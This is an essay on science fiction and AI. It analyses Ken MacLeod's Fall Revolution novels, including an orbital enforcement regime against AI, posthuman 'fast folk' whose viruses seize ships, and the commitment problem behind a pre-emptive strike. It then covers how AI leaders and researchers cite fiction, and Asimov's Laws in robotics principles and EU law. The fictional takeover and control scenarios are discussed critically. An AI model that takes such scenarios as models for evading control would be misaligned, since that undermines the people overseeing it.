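### What Scalzi says about AI

In 2016 Scalzi published a short comic piece called "The AI Are Absolutely Positively Without a Doubt Not Here to End Humanity, Honest". The title is funny only to people who already expect AI in a story to end humanity, so it is better evidence that the idea was familiar than that Scalzi believed it.

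His recent public objections are to AI writing tools. In a blog post of 31 July 2026, quoted in Writeo's *Two Sci-Fi Authors Just Explained, in Plain Terms, Why They Won't Touch* (2026), he rejected Microsoft's and Google's offers to help him write, with some swearing. He said that having these tools around his work at all was "bad enough from a provenance standpoint". Writeo, which sells writing software, takes him to mean that authors whose word processors contain AI tools may find it harder to prove that the words are their own.

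## MacLeod's Fall Revolution: runaway minds and the people who police them

Ken MacLeod's four Fall Revolution novels are largely about what people should do when machines outgrow their makers, a problem Scalzi's soldiers never face. MacLeod, born in Scotland in 1954, was a Trotskyist activist and a computer programmer before he published the first novel, *The Star Fraction*, in 1995. *The Stone Canal* (1996), *The Cassini Division* (1998) and *The Sky Road* (1999) followed. Reason's *Anarchies, States, and Utopias* explains that he builds rival societies, makes them compete, and is willing to let his utopias fail.

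### A ban enforced from orbit

*The Star Fraction* is set in the mid-twenty-first century, in a Britain that has broken up into tiny states with their own militias. The US/UN, which dominates the world, lets these states fight one another but forbids certain kinds of research, including artificial intelligence and ways of raising human intelligence. It keeps the list of forbidden topics secret and kills people who break the rules.

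Secrecy has one advantage, since ambitious people could use a published list to learn which dangerous ideas were promising. But scientists who don't know what is forbidden can't be sure of avoiding it. Cautious ones will give up harmless work, and the rest may not realize their mistake until the killers arrive. Janis Taine, one of the main characters, is studying drugs that affect memory when she has to flee.

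The ban evidently permits a good deal of machine intelligence. In Velcro City Tourist Board's 2007 interview *Science fiction and politics*, MacLeod recalls telling his agent that the book was about a man who gets killed "but his gun goes on fighting". The US/UN fears that a mind will emerge from the world's computer networks, and one does, from financial software that has helped to plan a revolution. Nobody set out to build it, so inspecting every laboratory on Earth would not have revealed it.

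As a last resort, the US/UN can use its orbital lasers to destroy the technology that such a mind needs, which would knock humanity back to the Stone Age. This threat may deter people who know about it and want to live, but it can't deter software that evolves by accident. Carrying it out would also harm humanity roughly as much as a hostile machine might. The US/UN would have to be confident that any artificial mind was worse than the end of civilisation, and decide before it knew what the mind wanted.

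The novel is an early fictional picture of enforced limits on AI, and no real authority has comparable powers. In the story the limits don't last, because the revolution brings down the US/UN. In a scene from *The Cassini Division* set in 2062, squatters drink in an abandoned orbital battle station, and one of them, a teenager, looks forward to uploading himself.

### Copies and robots in *The Stone Canal*

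New Mars, the colony in *The Stone Canal*, has no government, and people settle disputes through private courts and binding arbitration. Jonathan Wilde, an anarchist who died in the twenty-first century, wakes there in a cloned body beside a robot that runs another copy of his mind.

The colonists treat thinking machines as property. Dee Model, an artificial woman who belongs to Wilde's old rival David Reid, becomes self-aware and leaves him. Reid takes legal action to get her back, while abolitionists argue that a self-aware machine owns itself. The colonists believe that all people own themselves, so the dispute is about who counts as a person. People in the colony get protection by contract, and property can't sign contracts, so Dee needs help from people who already have the rights she is claiming.

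Dee's body is a clone of Wilde's dead wife, so Wilde meets a stranger with his wife's face. Scalzi used much the same situation nine years later with Jane Sagan, though there is no sign that he took it from MacLeod.

Wilde's own position is just as awkward. He remembers dying and blames Reid for it. He is either the man who died, in which case the victim is alive, or a copy who remembers a crime against somebody else. The robot remembers the same death, so a court would have to decide whether both, one or neither of them could claim compensation.

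### The fast folk

The "fast folk" began as human beings. The economist Hanson (2000) summarised their history in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, written for the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement that favoured life extension, uploading and expansion into space. Settlers in space split into people who wanted to help a struggling Earth and "Outwarders", who wanted to conquer the universe for themselves. The Outwarders seized resources by force, killed many of the others and uploaded more as slaves. At Jupiter they took a moon apart, ran millions of copies of uploaded minds to do the unpleasant work, and became the fast folk, minds each equivalent to about a million human ones. They also built the wormhole that leads to New Mars.

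Then they lost themselves in virtual realities. Viruses broadcast from Jupiter destroyed Earth's computers and telecommunications, so people on Earth had to use mechanical computers and do without radio.

MacLeod therefore depicts an intelligence explosion that stalls. Good expected each machine to design a better one, but the fast folk advance far enough to build a wormhole and then come to prefer their simulations to the outside world. The stall doesn't protect anyone else from the viruses.

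*The Cassini Division* opens in the twenty-fourth century, when the minds on Jupiter are becoming active again and some of them seem reasonable. If they run a thousand times faster than a brain, to use an invented figure, two centuries on Earth are 200,000 years to them. The beings who now want to talk may be as remote from the original Outwarders as living people are from the Stone Age, so it is hard to justify punishing them for the Outwarders' crimes. The people guarding Jupiter worry more about what the minds will do next than about those crimes.

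### The True Knowledge

Most of the solar system now belongs to the Solar Union, a peaceful socialist society. Its military elite, the Cassini Division, keeps the fast folk confined to Jupiter. The narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, is an officer in the Division. Glenn (2020) notes in *Diamond Age 75 (53)* that the Division is planning a pre-emptive strike against minds whose goals it can't understand.

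Ellen doesn't think she would be killing anyone, because she believes that uploaded minds have no inner life. *The downloadable boy* (MacLeod, 1999), an extract from the novel, shows her arguing the point with the teenager in the battle station. She calls uploading "dying" and he calls it "transcending". When she insists that machines have programs while people have purposes, he answers that people are machines too. She doesn't explain why a machine that copied everything a brain does would lack purposes.

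Her other reason is a philosophy called the True Knowledge. In the novel, a group of Japanese and Korean bonded labourers developed it in a camp whose library held only books by nineteenth-century writers such as Marx, Nietzsche and Darwin. The statistician Shalizi (2015) quotes its main passages in *The free development of each is the condition of the war*. The philosophy holds that living things survive by using other matter, including other living things. It also holds that nothing matters except what matters to somebody, and that there is no higher moral law, so people are free to do whatever is in their power. In this view, they should join those whose interests match their own and fight those whose interests conflict.

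This reasoning supports socialism within the Union because workers are stronger together than apart. It also supports killing the fast folk on Jupiter. If they break out, they will want matter and energy that humans also need, and they will be strong enough to take it. Ellen takes "good" to mean "good for us", so she sees nothing wrong in destroying them while she still can.

Mary-Lou Smith, a delegate to the Union's Solar Council, accepts the philosophy but rejects this conclusion. She asks Ellen who "us" is, and answers that "the possibility of working together" creates an "us" and that only its impossibility makes anyone an enemy. She argues that humans and posthumans are all minds in a mindless universe and should cooperate if they can. Shalizi thinks Ellen has "very much the worse" of this exchange, unless she can destroy the fast folk, in which case there would be no power left to join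 or fear.

That exception exposes a weakness in Smith's position. If cooperation is good only because it is advantageous, it stops being good as soon as killing is more advantageous. Smith needs either a moral rule that the True Knowledge doesn't contain or evidence that the fast folk would be valuable partners.

### Whether the fast folk could keep a promise

Shalizi gives an example of cooperation between selfish partners. Two bandits who work together make $1,000 each. If one betrays the other, the traitor makes $2,000 and the victim loses $500. If both betray each other, neither makes anything. In a single raid, betrayal pays better whatever the partner does.

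Repeated raids can change this. Suppose that after each raid there is a probability p of another, and that one betrayal ends the partnership for good. A loyal bandit can expect 1,000/(1 − p) dollars in total, while a traitor gets 2,000 once. Loyalty pays at least as well if p is one half or more. Selfish partners can therefore trust each other, but only if they expect to keep working together.

The political scientist Farrell (2015) argues in *Rationalism and the True Knowledge* that the fast folk do not meet this condition because they die or evolve into new beings so quickly that later retaliation hardly matters to them. At a thousand times human speed, they would experience a one-week wait for a reprisal as about 19 years.

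Farrell also points out that the fast folk will become vastly more powerful once they leave Jupiter. They may sincerely promise to behave, but by then nobody will be able to enforce the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Farrell notes that Ellen's reasoning is close to one of James Fearon's explanations of why rational states go to war.

The argument is alarming because it doesn't depend on the fast folk being wicked. It would equally justify destroying a rising power that meant to keep its word. It also gives the fast folk a reason to attack first if they know how Ellen thinks.

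A related difficulty came up on the Extropian list, where the Australian writer Broderick (2000), replying to Hanson, asked whether humans should fear the fast folk or welcome them as successors. Molloy (2000) answered that the fast folk would be "much more dangerous" if they could persuade humans to welcome them. That may be true, but if friendliness is treated as a warning sign, the fast folk have no way to show that they are harmless.

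The novel suggests one way for the weak to be safe among the strong. Ellen reflects that babies have power over adults because adults care about them and can't even wish to stop. A mind that cared about humans in this way wouldn't need the threat of punishment to treat them well. But Ellen admits that people could change this feeling if they wanted to, and one of Shalizi's commenters calls the passage a "cop-out" in a future where people can rewire their brains. The fast folk can redesign themselves, so their goodwill would protect humans only as long as they chose to keep it.

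The Union has to trust the Division too, since the Division is much better armed. Farrell thinks the arrangement works because the Division's members are "part-time altruists" who would die for the Union and don't use their weapons to exploit it. This restraint is hard to explain with the True Knowledge.

### How the story settles the dispute

The fast folk agree to stop the viruses and tell the Union how to reach New Mars. Traders from New Mars then ignore the Union's warnings and send ships to Jupiter, and viruses take over the ships. The Division responds by destroying all life and mind on the planet.

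Farrell concludes that Ellen "turns out to be *right*". She is right that contact was dangerous, but Hanson traces the attack only to "somewhere on Jupiter", which leaves open how many of the minds there took part. She is also wrong about consciousness, as she discovers when she spends time as an uploaded mind and finds that such minds do have an inner life. If so, the strike killed a population of conscious beings for something that only some of them may have done.

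Readers disagree about how to take this. In his first review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi (1999) couldn't say whether Ellen was humanity's saviour, the biggest mass murderer in history or both. Another review, *The Cassini Division*, calls her "uncomfortably genocide-happy" and complains that the plot proves her right about everything. But the plot can't show that her policy was right, because MacLeod decided what the fast folk would do. If he had written a treaty that held, Ellen's arguments would have been no better or worse.

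In a second message to the list (2000), Hanson noted that in the book, machines that look and think like humans are morally acceptable, but uploaded minds that abandon human form, speed and styles of thought are "an evil horror". On that view, being a machine wouldn't count against Dee Model. MacLeod doesn't separately argue that a strange way of thinking is a sign of evil, and the fast folk's crimes make this omission easy to miss.

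*The Sky Road* is set in a history where the fast folk never emerge. Myra Godwin leads a small Kazakh republic that has supported itself by selling nuclear deterrence to other states. She makes a different decision from the one in the earlier books, and the resulting war fills Earth orbit with wreckage. Broderick describes the novel as a rerun of history in which the singularity doesn't occur, or at least comes later. Earth escapes the fast folk without a Cassini Division but loses spaceflight for centuries. When people finally begin to build a spaceship again, they distrust digital computers.

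### "The Rapture for nerds"

In *The Cassini Division*, Ellen mocks the Outwarders' hopes as "the Rapture for nerds". Some Christians believe that in the Rapture, Christ will take believers up to heaven. Ellen's joke is that people who think themselves too scientific for religion expect computers to do the same for them. The phrase appears in the title of Shalizi's 1999 review.

Many people credit MacLeod with the more familiar version, "the rapture of the nerds". He told the 2007 interviewer that an Extropian had coined it in an article making fun of the movement, and that "the Rapture for nerds" was his own variation. He didn't name the article or its author. In an online discussion (Doctorow and Stross, 2012, *The Rapture of the Nerds*), the novelist Charles Stross similarly recalled MacLeod saying he had got the phrase elsewhere. The novel therefore helped to spread a joke that apparently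 began with the Extropians themselves.

Other writers soon used the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" more broadly. *The rapture of the nerds* (2009), a blog post, applies it to enthusiasm for uploading and credits MacLeod with coining it. In a MetaFilter discussion, *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2010), one commenter thought the singularity deserved the label, and another replied that MacLeod hadn't meant it as simply negative. Stross and Cory Doctorow used it as the title of a comic novel in 2012, though Stross described himself as "a skeptic, not a hater".

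Supporters of the singularity found the comparison irritating. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, Singularity Utopia (2011) replied that religion relies on supernatural miracles, whereas the singularity relies on human ability. The distinction is fair but doesn't quite answer the charge, since people can hold a belief about technology for religious reasons. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, the sociologist Hughes treats transhumanism as a modern form of hopes that people once expressed through religion and magic.

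Such a history may explain why the singularity appeals to people, but it can't show whether machines can design better machines. The phrase turns attention from the technology to the psychology of those who believe in it. MacLeod himself treated the two separately. In the interview he said he had no objection to the singularity in principle, and that it happens in his novel. He suspected human-level AI was much harder than people supposed, and also that the singularity's popularity was a sophisticated form of millenarianism, the belief in an imminent and total transformation of the world. In 2007 he thought the idea's moment had passed, but five years later people were still arguing about it, often in his words.

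### What MacLeod drew on, and who drew on MacLeod

MacLeod said in the same interview that he had also reused several phrases in *The Cassini Division* from the Extropians' article. He doesn't say whether he found the article on their mailing list, in their magazine or somewhere else. Salon (1999) reported that he spent much of his time online in newsgroups about science fiction, Trotskyism and libertarianism. This helps to explain why he gave the Extropians' ideas to one political faction and set another against it.

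Ellen describes uploading as stripping a brain away "layer by layer" and modelling it on a computer, which suggests the influence of Hans Moravec, Pohl's co-author on "Souls in Silicon". A decade earlier, Moravec's *Mind Children* had described a robot surgeon removing the brain a layer at a time and replacing each layer with a simulation. MacLeod doesn't mention Moravec in the interview, and he may have picked up the idea second-hand. Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* lists Moravec among the best-known names behind Extropianism, and uploading was a standard topic in the movement's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*.

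Any resemblance between these novels and later writing on AI risk could therefore plausibly come from a common source. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both posted to the Extropian list in the 1990s, so they could read about uploading and runaway machines there without reading MacLeod. MacLeod also used Vinge's word "singularity", which was already in circulation. No AI researcher or policymaker is known to have taken a proposal for controlling AI from the US/UN or the Cassini Division.

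Scholars have read MacLeod. Farrell mentions him in an academic paper on power and distrust, but its argument comes from political science. Hanson's work is closer to the subject because he studies how uploaded minds would affect the economy, but he had published an essay on this in 1994, four years before *The Cassini Division*. When he wrote to the Extropian list in 2000, he could find no earlier mention of the novel in the list's archives.

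Hanson remarked that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" and tried to take the book seriously as a criticism. He accepted that outsiders often saw Extropians as selfish and unsophisticated, and that people feared letting such characters have power. But he thought MacLeod was wrong about how history works. He argued that large social forces cause most change, that "selfish techie nerds are and will remain largely powerless", and that it was fantasy to think a few people could take over the world with something they had built in an obscure laboratory.

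## What researchers and company leaders say they took from fiction

Writing about MacLeod in 2000, Hanson expected "selfish techie nerds" to remain largely powerless. Since then, several keen readers of science fiction have come to run large AI companies, and they often talk about what they read. Elon Musk recommends a series of novels to anyone who wants a sense of life with AI. Researchers with much less power have also told interviewers how fiction influenced them, but they usually describe a smaller influence.

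### Twenty researchers in Britain

Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. Their paper, *What AI researchers read*, presents the interviews as a pilot study and combines them with evidence that others had gathered. They conclude that literature plays a role in six areas of AI research: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of social futures.

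The effects on research itself were modest. One interviewee, who worked on network technology, remembered when William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) came out. Its hackers move through a computer network as if it were a place. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, reports that the novel made the team think about a cooler interface but didn't give them their research ideas. Another interviewee, who worked on affective computing, which deals with human emotion, thought Agatha Christie's books had helped her better understand how people behave.

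One researcher said Isaac Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on her wish to become an expert in cognitive robotics. Such an expert is a real counterpart to Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in Asimov's stories. If the researcher remembers correctly, the stories may have changed the course of her career.

Science fiction can also contribute to community formation by giving researchers a sense of belonging. A major British AI research centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this to mean she ought to read them. In science communication, researchers mention *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator* because the public already knows them, sometimes only to explain why real AI is different. A researcher can do this without having learned anything from either story.

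One interviewee found Andrei Tarkovsky's films useful for thinking about ethics and minds, in addition to the philosophical literature. Another said Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* had helped cultivate an ethical self-consciousness. Most of the examples interviewees gave when discussing the societies AI might produce were science fiction, including Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and Banks's Culture novels. One interviewee also proposed the Bloomsbury group, the circle of writers and artists around Virginia Woolf, as a model for life after work.

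Dillon warns that direct influence, in which somebody builds what a novelist imagined, is "very rare" and that claims of it often turn out to be apocryphal. People commonly credit Arthur C. Clarke's fiction with the communications satellite, but Clarke proposed it in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* in 1945, while he was an officer in the Royal Air Force. One of his novels did prompt Marvin Minsky to work with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on a space elevator, a device for hauling things into orbit. They spent six months on it and failed, which is probably why this example is little known.

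Dillon suspects that the stories researchers most often refer to are mainly by white Anglo-American men, and that these stories may draw some people into the field while keeping others out. A newcomer who hasn't read Banks may feel slightly out of place in a room named after him. The narrow range of authors also limits which futures researchers can readily think of when they discuss where their work might lead.

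Dillon's examples include nothing by Pohl, Scalzi or MacLeod, but this is weak evidence that AI researchers ignore them. The examples are only a selection from the interviews, and even a complete list could omit authors whom some researchers read. If one researcher in ten would have named a Pohl novel, a random sample of twenty would include none of those researchers about 12% of the time.

### Herbert Simon's library

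In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) studied Herbert Simon (1916–2001), one of the founders of AI. In the 1950s Simon helped create the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Instead of using interviews, Wiscomb assembled an archive of about 37,000 documents from Simon's papers and compared his writing with about 450 books from his library.

Wiscomb emphasises Greek and Roman tragedy rather than science fiction. Simon loved and translated the tragedies, and Wiscomb uses them to interpret Simon's first book, *Administrative Behavior*, a study of how people in organisations make decisions. In Wiscomb's account, Simon then "transmigrated" the individual described in that book into the Logic Theorist.

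Wiscomb concludes that literary training "profoundly shaped" Simon's scientific work. The archive is good evidence that Simon knew the tragedies well, but their link to the program is a matter of interpretation, because he had also trained in political science and could have learned to think about decisions there.

The other main author Wiscomb discusses is the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. Simon met Borges in 1970 and talked with him about free will, but this was long after Simon had helped to write the Logic Theorist, so the conversation can't have contributed to it. Simon may have sought Borges out because he recognised his own ideas in the stories, which would make this a case of resemblance rather than influence.

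### Musk and the Culture

Banks (1954–2013) was a Scottish novelist and a socialist. His Culture novels are about a rich, spacefaring civilisation in which nobody needs money or has to work for a living. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats and look after the humans who live there.

In July 2026 Musk recommended Banks's Culture books as the "best envisioning of an AI future that I've read" during a 90-minute interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). Banks came up for only about a minute. Beddoes had asked how people would live once AI had taken their jobs, and how politics could get from today's anger to the "universal high income" that Musk expects. Before recommending the books, Musk said the transition would be bumpy and talked about the clerks who once calculated bank interest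 by hand.

Beddoes had already started reading *Excession*, one of Banks's Culture novels, because of Musk. She didn't find its future very appealing because the humans seemed to have so little agency beside the Minds. Musk replied that they did have agency. When she pointed out that Banks was a socialist whose political philosophy was very different from Musk's, Musk said he wasn't sure he entirely agreed. She then offered to accept that society could end up like the Culture, but said she was concerned about how it would get there, which was what she had originally asked. Musk had used the novels to describe an eventual future, but he could not draw on them to address taxes or unemployment during the transition.

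Musk praised the novels to Beddoes as a picture of the future, but he didn't say that they gave him his forecasts. The following month, a column in The Free Press described Musk as "explicitly acknowledging" in the interview that his ideas about AI's impact "came straight from the novelist". In December, Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had pointed to the Culture as his best "imagining" of a world without money, but by June, Fortune (2026) was describing the series as something he had cited as the inspiration for his predictions. Musk may have said something stronger on another occasion.

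Elon Musk has long admired Iain M. Banks, author of the Culture novels. In 2018 he called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", according to Tobias Carroll's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, and he has named several SpaceX craft after Culture ships. At a technology conference in 2024, he called the books the most accurate portrayal of a future with superintelligent AI, according to Language Log's *The future of AI*.

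Over the same years he changed his position on the danger. In 2023 he signed a public call to slow AI development down. Beddoes reminded him that a year before their interview he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. He replied that there was still some risk, but that he saw no way to stop AI and had decided to "look on the bright side". He admired Banks both when he wanted a slowdown and after he had given up on one, so the novels can't explain the change. *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, The Economist's article about the interview, observed that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". He sells AI and is developing humanoid robots, and the Culture makes both look attractive.

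Several critics doubt that Musk has understood Banks's Culture novels. Bellofiore and Vertova (2026), in *The billionaire who did away with money*, complain that he "takes the Minds and leaves the Culture". In the novels, people are free from want because their society has both built clever machines and abolished wage labour and private property. Musk keeps the machines and the abundance but says much less about who would own them. If the critics are right, Banks probably changed Musk's mind very little, because Musk took only the ideas that already suited him.

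In Iain M. Banks's novels, the utopian Culture has a branch called Special Circumstances, which does the dirty work that the Culture's principles seem to forbid. Boucher and McAvan argue in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026) that this arrangement lets the utopia justify authoritarian politics in the present. A powerful man who expected to deliver abundance eventually could, without misreading Banks, use this to excuse whatever he did in the meantime.

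Later in the interview, Musk said that *Star Wars*, which he saw when he was about six, was his first film in a cinema and that "maybe it had a profound effect on me, I suppose". Beddoes asked whether his life had been about making that future happen. He said yes, and added that he hadn't expected this when he was young. Because he builds rockets, he has an obvious reason to pick out *Star Wars* from everything he saw as a child, and he might have recalled a different influence if he had chosen another career.

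### Hassabis, Amodei and a winning strategy

The Culture has other admirers in the industry. Boucher and McAvan list Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman as people who say they read Banks. They also quote Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, calling the series "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can. A blogger writes in Educating Silicon's *My AI reading list* (2025) that the Culture is "by far the most common answer" when people describe a good future with AI. That is one person's impression, but the company leaders' statements fit it.

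When Hassabis calls the novels "formative", he is claiming that they influenced him, but not specifying how. "The best picture" is only a judgement about the books, which even someone who had just read them for the first time could make.

In the Culture, a professed model, the humans live well because the Minds are fond of them, and they could do little if that changed. Banks says little about how anyone first made such a machine reliably kind, which is the question that matters most to people who worry about misaligned AI. Pohl also skipped this question with Albert, the adviser whose loyalty was settled before the story began. Musk told Beddoes that the most important thing for safety was to make AI "maximally truth-seeking" and curious, but he offered this as his own intuition and didn't take it from Banks.

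Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has used the Culture in a more specific argument. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what powerful AI might do for biology, neuroscience, economic development, government and work. Early on, he warns against discussing these subjects in too "sci-fi" a tone, because it brings in unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable. At the end he discusses Banks's *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture visits a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a very complicated game, and beats the emperor at it.

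Amodei concludes that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy", in a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024). The plot of Banks's novel isn't evidence for this, but Amodei also argues that such values are the sum of many small decisions with clear moral force, and that they tend to bring people onto the same side. That argument doesn't depend on the novel, and historians could test it against real societies. Amodei seems to be using the story to illustrate a belief, and he doesn't say that he got the belief from it.

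Fiction is more likely to have influenced his next long essay on AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). It opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer who has detected a signal from an alien civilisation what single question she would put to the aliens. She would ask, "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" Amodei writes that his mind "keeps going back" to this scene when he thinks about AI.

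Amodei took the title of his essay from the film. Kahn (2026) describes the 20,000-word essay as a warning that AI will "test who we are as a species", and adolescence is a test that most people pass. Calling the same period an arms race, or an experiment on people who hadn't agreed to it, would lead readers to ask different questions. Sagan had also written about technological adolescence in his nonfiction, so Amodei could have found the phrase there, but he says it came from the film.

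The comparison is more comforting than it looks, because the astronomer has received a signal from somebody who survived and so knows that her question has an answer. Humanity has received no such signal from anyone who developed advanced AI and survived.

### Altman's one-word post and Yudkowsky's page of Vinge

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with a talking operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. On 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a fluent spoken conversation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". Johansson then said that Altman had asked her to voice the system and that she had refused. OpenAI withdrew a voice that many listeners thought resembled Johansson's, but said it belonged to another actress.

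The post shows that Altman had the film in mind at the launch and expected his followers to recognise it, but it alone can't show that the film affected the design. Altman had gone further in 2023, when he praised *Her* for foreseeing that people would use AI through conversation and said that it had given OpenAI some inspiration. This is direct testimony from someone in a position to know, but people had been typing to conversational programs since ELIZA in 1966, so the film can't have been the only source of the idea. It may have contributed more to the product's warm, slightly flirtatious voice than to the decision to build something people could talk to.

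The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has traced his choice of work to a page by Vernor Vinge that he read as a teenager. The page is a nonfiction note in a book of Vinge's science fiction. In it, Vinge explains why he couldn't write convincingly about a mind far greater than his own, and predicts the singularity.

As with Clarke's satellite, a science fiction writer influenced Yudkowsky by stating an idea plainly rather than through a story. The stories still mattered, because a teenager who didn't like science fiction would probably never have opened the book.

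### Readers who went elsewhere

Almost all of these accounts come from people who went into AI and remember fiction fondly. Nobody has compared them with similar people who read the same books and did something else. Suppose 60% of AI researchers had read Asimov by age fifteen. If 60% of equally mathematical people who became actuaries had also read him, reading him would not help explain who goes into AI. If only 20% of the actuaries had, Asimov might have influenced the choice of career, but an early love of machines might also have caused both the reading and the career.

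Without such a comparison, people can fit almost any life to a theory of influence. The blogger at Educating Silicon believes that most people are "aiming towards or away from things we read as teenagers". This may well be true, but an engineer who builds thinking machines could be described as aiming towards Asimov, and someone who campaigns against them as aiming away from *The Terminator*.

Public figures also have reasons to mention some books and not others. Praising the Culture series lets the head of an AI company present superintelligence as generous and witty, and Boucher and McAvan cite a 2017 remark that the series is "a reassuring tonic" to technology leaders. The interviewees in Dillon's study had less to promote, so the network researcher's modest claim about a cooler interface is easier to believe than a billionaire's grander claims.

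Two readers can also draw different conclusions from the same novel. Beddoes picked up *Excession* because Musk had recommended the series, but disliked the future that Musk hopes to build.

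## Traces of fiction in research papers, laws and products

Anyone can check whether a research paper or a law names a science fiction story, but papers on computing seldom do. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) searched 5,812 papers from CHI, the leading conference on how people interact with computers, for six science fiction terms. It found 175 references in 83 papers, or about one paper in seventy. After reading the references in context, the researchers sorted the papers into five themes, including new ways of interacting with machines, changes to the human body, and robots and AI.

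Their search would miss a paper that mentioned HAL 9000 without calling it science fiction. Mubin and colleagues (2019) instead searched the computing literature for well-known fictional robots. Both methods count papers that mention a film only to enliven the opening sentence. Tracing one idea from document to document is slower, but it can show how people used the story.

### Asimov's Three Laws

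Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the easiest science fiction idea to trace in research papers, laws and products. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov first stated all three in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*.

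Two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun, and one of them casually tells a robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool. When Speedy doesn't come back, they find him running in a wide circle around the pool and babbling scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan. Something near the pool could destroy him, and his makers gave him an unusually strong Third Law because he was expensive, while the casual order carries little weight.

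Invented numbers can illustrate the deadlock. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a strength of 4 wherever he is. The danger pushes him away with a strength of 10 at the pool, falling by 1 for every 100 metres of distance. The two are equal at 600 metres. If he goes closer, self-preservation outweighs the order and he retreats, and if he drifts further out, the order is stronger and he returns. An order with a strength of 12 would have sent him straight to the selenium, because the push never exceeds 10.

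The engineers try increasing the danger, but this only moves the circle outwards (to a kilometre, if the danger at the pool rises to 14). Finally one of them walks out into the deadly heat where Speedy can see him. The First Law outweighs everything else, so Speedy comes to save him.

Under the Laws as written, the robot Speedy in Asimov's "Runaround" would go to the pool whatever the danger, because the Second Law (obey orders) outranks the Third (protect yourself). He gets stuck because Asimov weighed the Laws against each other instead of ranking them strictly. Engineers face the same choice between a strict ranking, which can make a robot destroy itself over a trivial order, and weights, which can cancel out in a situation nobody tested.

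In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)". "Inspired by Asimov", they asked how to define harm formally and how a program could avoid it without an impossible amount of calculation. One of their examples was a software agent that frees up disk space by deleting files nobody has backed up. They proposed letting users specify conditions that the agent must never disturb and others that it must restore before it finishes.

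The researchers named Asimov as the source of their question, which is about as strong as documentary evidence of influence gets. They couldn't take the answer from him because he never defined "harm" in a way a program could use.

Other writers on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, have mostly argued against the Laws. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (2008) found them an unsatisfactory basis for the field, whatever a machine's moral status, and used another Asimov story, "The Bicentennial Man", to discuss why. Robin Murphy and David Woods rewrote the Laws in "Beyond Asimov" (2009). Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the people and machines working together meet the highest legal and professional standards.

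### The British and European versions

In September 2010 two British research councils gathered about 25 people to discuss the ethics of robotics. In *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, a blog post written at the meeting, the roboticist Winfield (2010) considered it inevitable that Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would come up, though he had always insisted that they had "no value whatsoever".

The group published five principles online the next year. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints them with an introduction that states all three Laws and cites Asimov's 1950 collection *I, Robot*. The paper calls the Laws a useful point of departure, but also "fictional devices" that "simply don't work in practice". A robot can't know all the ways in which a person might come to harm, or understand every order when people themselves get confused about instructions. Asimov's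 own stories are full of loopholes. The paper's main objection is that the Laws tell robots how to behave, as if they were people, when any real law has to apply to the humans who design and use robots.

*The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) describes the first three principles as deliberate corrections of Asimov's three laws, in the same order. Asimov's first law forbids robots to harm people, whereas the first principle says people should not design robots solely or primarily as weapons, "except in the interests of national security". The second principle replaces obedience with human responsibility and says robots should comply with existing law as far as is practicable. The third replaces self-preservation with the aim that products be safe and secure.

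The commentary contains smaller traces of the fiction. The group deleted a phrase that would have allowed owners to build "self-defence" into a robot. One of its general messages began as a "0th" rule, the number Asimov had given to a law he added in later fiction. Without Asimov, the group would probably have reached similar views about responsibility, but it is unlikely to have put them in this order or included a rule zero. A British Standard that guides manufacturers on the ethical design of robots later incorporated the principles, the group's correction of a 1942 story.

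The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) begins with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem and Čapek's robot. A later clause says that Asimov's Laws, which he wrote for robots, apply to "the designers, producers and operators of robots", since the Laws "cannot be converted into machine code". The footnote cites "Runaround" but misdates it to 1943. The final version omits a condition from an earlier draft (European Parliament, 2017), which had limited this reading to the time before robots became self-aware, if they ever did. That condition implied that the Laws might one day bind the robots directly.

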